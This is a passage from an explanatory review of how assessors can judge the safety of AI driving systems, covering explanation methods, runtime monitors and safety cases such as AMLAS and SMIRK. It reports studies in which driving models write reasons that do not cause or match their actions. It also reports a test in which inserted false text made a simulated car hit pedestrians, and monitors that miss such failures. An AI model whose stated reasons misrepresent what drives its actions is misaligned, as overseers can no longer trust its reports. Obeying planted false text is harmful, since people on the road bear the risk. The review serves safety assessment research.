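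Their classification of counterfactuals as non-causal is also questionable. It suits a method that looks for a small change to a model's input, but Yaacov and colleagues remove a possible cause and rerun the whole drive, which is an intervention. The scoring is most useful for rejecting evidence. If a developer offers a SHAP ranking as a chain of causes, an assessor can reject it without investigating its quality. A good score is a much weaker reason to accept evidence, because a causal model with wrong arrows would still pass.

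### Seven disturbances in 1,996 clips

The pilot shows how large that weakness can be. Priyadershi and colleagues took 1,996 real driving clips and added seven disturbances at several strengths: brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor. This gave 79,840 cases, including the clean clips. They ran a driving model on these cases and applied three of the six methods to the results.

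The structural causal model linked only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise) to changes in the planned path. A less strict statistical test added fog, but no setting the researchers tried added the other three. A plain comparison between the clean and disturbed versions of each clip showed that all seven changed the path. The researchers attribute the misses to the statistical test, which had trouble detecting small effects in columns that were mostly zeros.

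SHAP did only moderately well, placing the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 per cent of the failures where the driving model's written reasons had not changed. In one case, a brighter image shifted the planned path by 32 metres as the car approached a stop signal. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, and the causal model identified a symptom instead of the cause. Attempts to identify the disturbance from its later effects were correct 30.4 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been correct 30.8 per cent of the time.

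Priyadershi and colleagues describe the plain comparison as correlational evidence, but they added the disturbances themselves. Comparing the same clip with and without fog is therefore an experiment, and it provides evidence at Pearl's second level, intervention. It does not show the steps between the fog and the path. Still, a simple behavioural test identified dangerous conditions better than either explanation method.

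### Models that people can follow

Rudin used the heat maps of the husky to help argue that, in high-stakes uses, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched a network on every input would be as complicated as the network. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. Her research group has developed classifiers made of a few if-then rules that anyone can apply by hand.

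This is persuasive when the inputs mean something to people, such as a patient's age or a car's speed. But a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and a rule about one of them would be no easier to understand than a weight in a neural network. Rudin's group has also designed networks that compare an input with typical examples, but Cima and colleagues point out that nobody can follow these by hand either, because they still contain ordinary neural networks. They leave interpretable models aside because they assume, without testing it, that none would perform well enough for their applications.

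Developers can still apply Rudin's advice to part of a car's software. Once the perception system has estimated distances and speeds, readable rules such as a control barrier function can limit what the planner does, but those rules depend on the estimates.

### Evidence without an explanation

Cima and colleagues also argue that an assessor may not need to understand individual outputs. If developers document their data, control the training and derive a statistical limit on errors for new inputs, they have explained why the system as a whole can be expected to work. Cima and colleagues consider this a stronger explanation than any available for complex human decisions. Authorities license pilots on the basis of training and tests, without explaining what happens in their brains.

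This hardly counts as an explanation, because it gives no reason for any particular error. But it is the right type of evidence for a claim about how often the system fails, which a heat map cannot support. As with any test result, its weakness is that the test data may not represent the conditions of use.

If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, testers can expose the shortcut without any explanation method by using images of pedestrians elsewhere, but they have to think of crossings first, and a heat map can give them the idea. The National Academies committee accordingly compares explanations to debuggers for data, and notes that using them takes a lot of labour.

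*Explainable AI* (2026) compares explaining an AI system to inspecting a structure, and proposes explanation as a route to certification. Engineers who inspect bridges and aircraft can measure how often an inspection finds a crack of a given size. Before treating a clean result from an explanation method as strong evidence of safety, an assessor needs to know how often the method detects faults.

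Suppose an assessor is 50 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that an inspection of its network wrongly flags 5 per cent of cars that are this safe. If the inspection also flags 20 per cent of cars that are not, a clean result raises the assessor's confidence only to 54 per cent. In Zhao and colleagues' method, this reduces the death-free driving needed from 273 million miles to about 257 million. If the inspection instead flags 90 per cent of the cars that fall short, confidence rises to about 90 per cent and the driving needed falls to about 64 million miles. Researchers could measure the detection rate by planting known faults in networks and counting how many each inspection method finds.

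When an explanation reveals a fault, developers can use that finding even if they don't know what share of faults explanations reveal. For example, if a heat map for a pedestrian detector highlights the zebra crossing, engineers can photograph pedestrians on streets without one and count how many the detector misses.

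## When the model states its own reasons

A vision-language-action model supplies an explanation without a separate explanation method. It writes a reasoning trace before or with each movement, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". Priyadershi and colleagues scored such text only by its type, so their scores can't show whether a particular model's text is faithful. Researchers can test this by changing the text and checking whether the car's path changes too.

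### Where the words come from

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual stages of training. The network first learns to imitate recorded human driving that comes with written explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewards it, mainly for planning a path close to the human driver's.

An explanation attached to a recording gives a plausible reason for what the human driver did. It cannot describe the network's own computation, because the network had not yet learned to drive when the explanation was written. The network therefore learns to write what an annotator would write about a similar scene. Whether its planner uses those words depends partly on how the developers connected the two:

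- **AutoVLA** produces words and then movements as one sequence, so the words are part of the input to every movement.
- **Alpamayo**, a family of open models from NVIDIA, writes one sentence about the manoeuvre and its cause. A separate part then generates the path from the network's internal numbers for both the images and the sentence.
- **ORION** answers three rounds of questions about the scene, the important objects and the driving decision. It condenses the result into a list of numbers, and its planner works from that list instead of the words.

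In all three designs, information from the images can also reach the planner without passing through the text. The images may therefore cause both the sentence and the braking, just as rain causes both the wipers to run and pedestrians to be missed. The sentence would then match the braking without having caused it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, calls such after-the-fact rationalisation the core risk of models that describe a scene before acting.

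Writing out its reasoning also slows a model down. In one comparison in the survey, a model that did this took 6.58 seconds, while one that kept its reasoning in internal numbers took 4.46 seconds and planned slightly better. Some developers therefore use written reasoning in training but shorten or drop it on the road, so an assessor has less text to examine.

### Editing the reasons while the images stay the same

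Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four driving models at KAIST, a South Korean university. Their main test has five steps:

1. Run the model on a recorded scene and save its text and its planned path.
2. Keep the images and all other inputs the same, but edit the text, for example by reversing the decision.
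3. Have the model compute the path again from the edited text.
4. Measure the average distance between matching points on the two paths.
5. Do the same with a paraphrase of the original text, and subtract the result.

The last step is necessary because a network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. If *D* is the average distance from the original path, the formula is:

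Effect of the edit = *D*(edited text) − *D*(paraphrase)

Suppose a model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian. The table gives invented distances travelled along a straight road.

| Text supplied to the planner | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 8.0 m | 14.0 m | 18.0 m | – |
| Paraphrase | 8.1 m | 14.2 m | 18.3 m | 0.2 m |
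| "The road is clear, keep speed" | 8.4 m | 15.1 m | 20.7 m | 1.4 m |

The effect of the edit is 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 metres. To judge whether this is large, Manalu and colleagues also blank the camera images and measure how far the path moves. If blanking moved this path by 4 metres, the effect would be 30 per cent of the camera response.

The formula measures how far the path moves but not in which direction. If the car had braked harder after the edit, contrary to the new text, that would also have counted as an effect.

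### Four models and five edits

Manalu and colleagues applied five edits to the text in AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo. Two edits tested whether the model needs any text, by deleting it or replacing it with meaningless filler. The other three changed the meaning, by having a language model rewrite the decision, negating it with a fixed template, or swapping in a decision from another scene. The table shows the edits' average effects as percentages of each model's camera response.

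| Model | Delete | Filler | Rewrite | Negate | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

ORION's figures come from 799 scenes in one dataset, and the others from 349 driving events in another. AutoVLA ran on both datasets and reacted most to deletion and filler on each.

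AutoVLA and ORION react mainly to whether normal text is present. Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that reacts clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its text moved the planned path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. It seems to plan much the same path without the text, though a wrong sentence can move the path off course.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because the largest effect is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is demanding, since blanking the cameras removes the road and all the traffic, while an edit changes one decision. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path 2.1 metres further than the paraphrase did, which is more than the width of a car.

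Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the text depends on what is in the images. For three of the models, they used photorealistic editing software to erase an object that the model had given as a reason, then ran the model again. The new text never cited the missing object, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its path stayed about the same. They do not report how often this happened.

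### Agreement is a poor guide to cause

In the unedited scenes, AutoVLA's path went to the side its text had stated in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. Alpamayo 1.5, the model whose text influenced its path most, was therefore much worse than AutoVLA at describing its path.

Manalu and colleagues judged direction by whether the path ended to the left or right, which can mislead when the road bends. In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left, but its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The road bent to the right, and the car had moved left within its lane. Alpamayo often describes small adjustments like this, so bends in the road could explain some of the 84 contradictions.

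In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal when they tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. They compared each model's stated intention to speed up, hold speed or slow down with its action. ORION's words and actions agreed in at least 74 per cent of cases in every situation they tested. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13 per cent at one stage of the approach to a stopped car, partly because its text still gave braking as the intention after the car had slowed to a crawl.

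Nguyen and colleagues then inserted text, and each insertion changed Alpamayo 1.5's plan in the direction the words implied. On an empty road, a sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance the model planned to travel over two seconds by 0.39 metres, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres.

ORION's planner reacted to inserted text, but not to its meaning. Inserting a text that ORION had once written while braking shortened its planned travel over three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

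### Knowing what matters in a scene

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify causes. At a junction, for example, a green light may be why the car is moving. A pedestrian waiting at the kerb has no effect yet but would if she stepped out, and a parked van is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such distinctions, covering all of Pearl's causal levels, and put them to 13 models.

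Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, had the best score at 70.6 per cent, and the best driving model reached 69.3 per cent. Guessing would give 45.8 per cent. Chembu and colleagues paired Cosmos-Reason-2 with Alpamayo 1.5 because the two share a language backbone, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9 per cent. It seems to have lost much of its ability to answer these questions when it was trained for driving.

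Across the 13 models, the scores had almost no correlation with how closely the planned paths matched human driving. This is a good reason not to infer safe driving from good answers, but it does not show whether an individual model's text influences its path.

Two further tests come closer. In one, the researchers asked each model to plan a path as if something in the scene, such as the colour of a light, had been different. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34.0 per cent.

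In the other, they replaced the models' text with reasons for contradictory manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change, even when they hid some of its inputs. Another driving model, OpenREAD, also kept the same path as long as it had the images. They offer this result, from a single scene, as proof that such a disconnect can exist.

### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo 1.5

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly affects its actions, Manalu and colleagues call the link between text and actions in these models weak, and Chembu and colleagues found no effect in the one scene they tested. The measurements agree more than these conclusions do, since both of the larger editing studies found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text and that ORION mostly does not.

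Closed-loop testing accounts for only part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues found the effect in single plans too, but it grew when they inserted the same false text at every step of a drive. When that text was about a car ahead, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.1 metres behind its normal progress after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after about six. A test of single plans, like the one at KAIST, therefore understates the effect a persistent false reason can have. The instruction to accelerate had no detectable effect in closed loop on that road.

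The choice of baseline matters more. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect with the ordinary variation between plans, while Manalu and colleagues compare it with the effect of blanking the cameras. The study that reports weak coupling found larger shifts in metres, although it measured them over a longer path. It would be hard to tell from the distances alone which study called the effect strong.

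The scenes differ as well. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, so CARLA's computer-generated images are unfamiliar to it and probably carry less weight against the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. They also showed how much the influence of the text depends on the images. They put an obstacle on the road and inserted text stating that the way was clear:

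| Obstacle | Drives in which Alpamayo 1.5 hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Without the inserted text, the car stopped every time. False text was most dangerous when the obstacle was hard to see, which suggests a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk would be at particular risk.

Chembu and colleagues may have chosen a scene in which the images were unambiguous. That would not explain why the path stayed the same when they hid inputs from the model, so the conflict is unresolved. Because their result comes from one scene and the opposing evidence from several hundred, it is more likely that Alpamayo 1.5's text usually has some influence.

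How much a model's stated reasoning influences its actions depends on training. Alpamayo-R1 has the same basic design as version 1.5, but its responses to inserted text in the CARLA simulator were three to five times weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this difference to the reinforcement learning NVIDIA used on version 1.5 to make its actions match its words. Yu and colleagues describe similar training for R1, whereas Manalu and colleagues state that R1 had none. The released R1 weights may differ from the version in NVIDIA's paper.

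### Checking the words against the path while driving

Even if the text did not cause the path, a disagreement between them could indicate a problem. Yu and colleagues tested this idea for use in a runtime monitor. They collected 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and judged by hand whether each text was suitable for checking a path.

A third of the texts (50) failed, and 43 of these contained a claim about the scene that the images did not support. Texts about keeping in lane were reliable more often (61 of 75) than texts about changing lanes (16 of 42).

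For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. Disagreement between text and path was therefore a warning sign, although most disagreements were harmless.

The automatic monitor gives the text and the path to another model, called the judge, which scores how well they match. Adding the path's position relative to the lane improved the results with all four judges, mainly because the judges no longer misclassified bends in the road as manoeuvres. The table shows the results with lane positions.

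| Judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo 1.5 makes ten plans a second, and only Jev is nearly fast enough to keep up. But Jev flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths, which at that rate would mean about four false alarms a second. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent.

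The results also depend on people having removed the unreliable texts beforehand, which nobody can do on the road. The 50 pairs the researchers removed included 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set. The researchers checked recorded plans, so they could not show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

A more basic weakness of the monitor is that the text and path it compares come from the same network and images. If the network misses a pedestrian, it may write that the lane is clear and plan to hold its speed. The text and the path then agree, so the monitor raises no alarm. This is another common-cause failure. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text.

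### Checking the steps in between

Foutter and colleagues discuss robots in general but ran all their experiments on driving models. They point out that a reasoning trace can be functional, meaning it improves the robot's performance, without being faithful. When they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes, the path often improved even where the trace stayed the same or got worse.

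They argue that comparing the final decision with the path is not enough, because the steps leading to the decision may be wrong or unconnected. Their method splits the trace into a scene description, a justification and a decision. It then checks the description against the images, the justification against the description, the decision against the justification, and the path against both the decision and the justification. They trained a model called Pinocchio to make these checks and used its outputs as a reward when training a driving model.

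On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 per cent of the resulting outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 per cent under a reward for path accuracy alone. The average path error was about 4 per cent higher. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the labels that Pinocchio learned from and also scored the final outputs, so some of the gain may come from Pinocchio learning to agree with Gemini.

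Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their model responded properly in both words and path in five scenes (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. That difference is too small to show that faithful training makes a model better at handling rare dangers.

They acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still compute its path without using the text. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a trace to be faithful, so an assessor would still need to edit the text and measure the effect on the path.

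### What an assessor can use the text for

If a model's explanation for braking is that there was a pedestrian, this is weak evidence that a pedestrian was there, let alone that the pedestrian was the reason. ORION's statements about the colour of red lights less than 10 metres away were correct only 54 per cent of the time. An assessor has to check such claims against the images before using them.

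Treating the sentence as the cause of the braking requires much more evidence. Someone must have run the intervention test on the same version of the model, in similar scenes, because the results differ greatly between models and even between two versions of Alpamayo. An average effect over many scenes also doesn't show whether this sentence influenced this stop. To find out, engineers can edit the sentence for that scene and have the model plan again.

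Like a heat map, the text is more useful as a source of tests. If parked vans repeatedly appear in it as the reason for slowing down, engineers can erase the vans and measure what happens to the path. A consistency monitor can also help, as long as its developers measure how many unsafe paths it misses in the conditions where the car will drive.

A reasoning trace that influences the vehicle's path is also a hazard that needs analysis. Nguyen and colleagues point out that neither kind of model is ideal: ORION is less vulnerable to errors in its text, but the text does not explain its driving, while in Alpamayo 1.5 a false sentence can cause a crash. Developers who train a model to follow its stated reasoning more closely therefore also need to limit the harm a false sentence can cause, for example with a guard that checks the path without using the text.

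## Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A car's developer may have test results, a proof about the brakes, a runtime monitor and a million miles of driving, but still has to explain why, taken together, these show that the car is safe enough.

### The parts of a case

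Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians in time". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Developers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they can support each one directly with evidence.

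A safety case also states its context, such as the car, streets and weather it covers. It also states its assumptions, which are conditions the argument relies on without proving. KAN, a German commission for occupational safety in standard-setting, gives the example of an electrical product whose safety may depend on the user having some experience. Writing assumptions down lets people check later whether they still hold.

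### A small case for a detector at dusk

Suppose a developer wants to argue that a pedestrian detector is adequate on dry city streets, by day and at dusk, at up to 30 miles an hour. "Adequate" has to be defined with a number, so the main claim might be that, in at most 1 encounter in 10,000, the detector finds a pedestrian too late for the car to stop. The table divides this claim into five smaller ones, with invented figures.

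| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for this car. | Hazard analysis, and failure rates for radar and lidar | Radar and lidar fail in the same encounters as the camera. |
| 2. The detector achieves this rate in tests. | 30,000 recorded encounters without a late detection | Annotators overlooked the same pedestrians as the detector. |
| 3. The test encounters represent the domain. | Counts of encounters by light, clothing, distance and type of street | An important condition is missing from the list. |
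| 4. The car recognises when it is leaving the domain. | Tests of the monitors for rain and darkness | The monitor reacts too slowly. |
| 5. The rate stays this low in service. | The fleet's log of late detections | The log omits pedestrians whom every sensor missed. |

The 30,000 encounters come from the rule for clean records, *n* ≈ 3/*r*. They make claim 2 fairly strong, but claim 3 is the weakest. If 5 per cent of the encounters took place at dusk, a clean record over those 1,500 supports a rate of only 1 in 500. The developer can fix that by recording more encounters at dusk, but nobody can do the same for a condition that is missing from the list.

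Field results support claim 3 as well as claim 5, because they come from the domain itself. If each car meets someone in its path once every ten hours, 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day will have another 30,000 encounters in a month, but by then the public will already have been exposed to the risk.

An explanation of the detector's outputs would mostly give reasons to doubt the claims in this safety case. A heat map that highlights a zebra crossing, for example, supports none of the five claims and casts doubt on claim 3.

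### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case around a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each of which also produces its own part of the written argument.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
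| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole car, its design and its surroundings | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | The measurable targets | Requirements for the data, and separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification |
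| 4. Learning | The targets and the first two datasets | A trained model, internal test results and a log of design decisions |
| 5. Verification | The model, the targets and the verification data | Results of independent tests or proofs for every target |
| 6. Deployment | The model, the car's safety requirements and a set of realistic scenarios | Test results for the whole system, and a log of the errors to expect |

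In stage 2, developers turn a requirement stated in everyday language into something they can measure. "Identify the pedestrian in the correct position" might become a rule that the box drawn around her must be at most 10 per cent larger than the smallest box that would contain her. A single accuracy figure is rarely enough, because some errors are worse than others. For example, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is much less dangerous than reading it as 70.

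Stage 3 is a check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from men. For completeness, they use a set of traffic sign images with 16,856 possible combinations of sign and viewing conditions. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, and ask developers to justify the gaps.

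Developers must not see the verification data used in stage 5, or they could adjust the model to suit those samples. In stage 6 they also arrange to monitor their assumptions. If the detector's safety case assumes daylight, for example, the car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark.

AMLAS would organise most of the evidence for claims 2 to 4 in the small case, but not for claim 1. It assumes that the requirements from the car's wider safety process are correct, and KAN points out that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe". Under AMLAS, developers should treat interpretability as a safety requirement only if they can link it to a safety outcome.

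### A complete case for a simulated car

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six AMLAS stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, and published the safety case with the code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its operational design domain is limited to rural single-lane roads under an overhead sun, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed all 34 of the documents, datasets and other items that AMLAS prescribes.

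SMIRK's radar raises an alert when a collision is less than four seconds away. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. To prevent the car from braking hard for something harmless, a monitor rejects detections that do not resemble the training data. The table gives results on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
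| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the monitor's help, and the monitor made it miss pedestrians about 18 times as often. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK met every requirement, but they give two different limits for the share of sequences with two or more misses. They first state the limit as 1 per cent, which SMIRK exceeds, and later compare the result with a limit of 3 per cent. One of the figures may be a slip, but whether SMIRK met every requirement depends on which is right.

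The breakdown by type of pedestrian is more worrying. Across all distances, the monitor caused misses in 2,762 further images, 2,546 of which showed men. The complete system missed 3.8 per cent of the men and 0.13 per cent of the women, although SMIRK is required to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The simulator has only eight pedestrian figures, so the gap may have arisen because the monitor classified one male figure as unfamiliar. The miss rate was higher still for partly hidden pedestrians, at 22 per cent, but they made up so few of the images that they barely affected the average.

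In tests of the whole system, SMIRK started to brake in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. It also passed 25 slightly altered versions. If these 50 scenarios were a random sample of encounters, the results would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6 per cent of them.

The evidence that SMIRK avoids false braking is weaker. The simulator contains only what programmers put in it, and the only objects the researchers added were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. SMIRK never braked for any of these in the system tests, but that gives little idea of how it would respond to a dog or a life-size advertisement showing a person. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are limited and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

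### What the standards add

SMIRK's developers worked with two of the four main standards for a safety case like this. One, ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, deals with faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether people could still prevent the harm, and the rating determines how rigorous their work must be. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can brake. A driverless car has nobody to brake, so the same detector would need a much stronger safety case.

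ISO 21448, on functional insufficiencies, became a full standard in 2022. It adds a search for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as a dark coat against a dark wall. It covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, so a safety case based on it would not address stickers put on a stop sign to mislead the vehicle.

Neither standard explains in detail how to assure a trained network. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, does this for AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, data management, and the argument that the evidence is sufficient. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires.

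UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists subjects that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but lets developers choose their technology and test methods. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles, so the developer still has to justify claim 1.

### A case for a car that takes instructions

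*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a research vision-language-action model that can drive in the CARLA simulator and respond to instructions in ordinary language. A passenger may ask SimLingo to do something dangerous, which is a hazard that SMIRK does not have.

They began with a hazard analysis of nine situations, including crossing a junction, changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each, they considered what would happen if the car followed a dangerous instruction. They also recorded the expected results of following safe instructions, which an ordinary hazard analysis would leave out, because a car that refused every instruction would be useless. They then wrote two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that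 it accepts safe ones. Both support the main claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, which they made in the stated context of the simulator, the single camera and the random behaviour of other road users.

This gives assessors a clear but incomplete list of what someone has to show. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to later work, along with inconsistent perception, uncertainty and explainability. Omitting those instructions is serious because unpredictable language is the hazard that prompted the case, and nine driving situations do not cover the many ways a passenger might phrase a request.

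Rejecting a dangerous instruction also depends on perception. "Reverse" is a safe instruction if nobody is behind the car, but a model that fails to detect a child there may accept it because the path appears clear. The claim that the model rejects dangerous instructions is therefore no stronger than the claim that it detects people.

SimLingo can also comment on its own driving. Explainability is still future work, so the safety case gives no reason to treat that commentary as evidence of why the car acted.

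### Recording doubts

The last step of the procedure that Yu and colleagues propose is to search the system's documents for evidence supporting each of the smallest claims. The procedure has no explicit step for seeking evidence against them. Other methods add one by writing defeaters into the case. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim may be false or its support inadequate, like those in the last column of the dusk table.

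A defeater can challenge a claim, the evidence for it, or the reasoning that connects them. A video of a missed pedestrian contradicts claim 2, while a discovery that annotators had mislabelled the images would undermine the evidence for it. Even if the evidence is accurate, the reasoning may be weak, since 30,000 encounters on the same three streets give little indication of how the system would perform in the rest of the city. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases. Developers have to refute each one, change the system, or admit that some doubt remains. SMIRK's developers could answer the defeater about men by retraining the monitor, or by showing that the misses are too brief to delay braking.

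Some researchers want to express the remaining doubt as a number. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the five claims about the dusk detector, the five doubts of 5 per cent add up to 25 per cent, so the assessor can be at least 75 per cent confident that all five claims are true. Abeywickrama and colleagues list more elaborate methods. Bayesian networks update probabilities as evidence arrives, Dempster–Shafer theory can leave some belief unassigned when evidence is incomplete, and Baconian methods base confidence on how many reasons for doubt the assessor has eliminated.

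Critics distrust such figures because they can change when nobody has learned anything new about the car. If the assessor splits claim 3 into one claim about daylight and another about dusk, and is 95 per cent confident in each, the total falls to 70 per cent. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for quantifying confidence and showed that these could give implausible results. They knew of little evidence that any of the methods would be trustworthy when used by working safety engineers. A number can still help developers find the claim that contributes most of the doubt, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the car is safe enough.

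Independent review does not require a number for the whole case. Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party check the evidence and the reasoning. Borg and colleagues had reviewers inspect the requirements and the data specification separately before they met, which led to two new requirements. They also used the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how much work remained. The simplest version of this method is:

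Estimated total faults = (faults found by A × faults found by B) / faults found by both

If reviewer A finds 20 faults, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious faults. SMIRK's reviewers came from the organisations that took part in the project, so they were not independent of it.

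### When field data contradict the case

UL 4600 requires developers to connect their claims to measurements taken in service, called safety performance indicators. Koopman, who led its drafting, describes an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. Crossing the threshold means the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

For the dusk detector, the developer could count late detections. A fleet that has 30,000 encounters a month would have three late detections on average if it were exactly at the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000. The choice of threshold involves a trade-off:

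| Late detections in a month that reopen the case | Chance of a false alarm at the claimed limit | Chance of noticing that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 18% | 71% |
| 7 or more | 3% | 39% |

With the higher threshold, the developer would have about a 78 per cent chance of noticing a doubled rate within three months.

An indicator works only if something records the failure. If the camera misses a pedestrian but the lidar detects her, the car can log the disagreement, but if every sensor misses her and she steps back onto the kerb, there is no record of the miss. Outside reports can fill some of these gaps, as when the Austin school district recorded Waymo's cars passing its buses.

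Reopening a safety case by hand is slow and error-prone. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework in which a label links each claim to a monitor. If an assumption fails, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as open again. Engineers then work out which other claims the change affects and begin with those that matter most for safety or take the least effort to recheck. So far the researchers have built only the part used before deployment, which updates the argument when the results of formal verification change.

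The safety case must also be reviewed when the software changes. Lee and colleagues point out that developers who build on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. A car company in that position would need a contract or a technical means to keep the model fixed. Otherwise, its test results could come from a model the car no longer uses.

### The objection from confirmation bias

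Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the basic task of a safety case is a mistake, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence for that and explain away the rest. In traditional hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could hurt someone.

Her main example was the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

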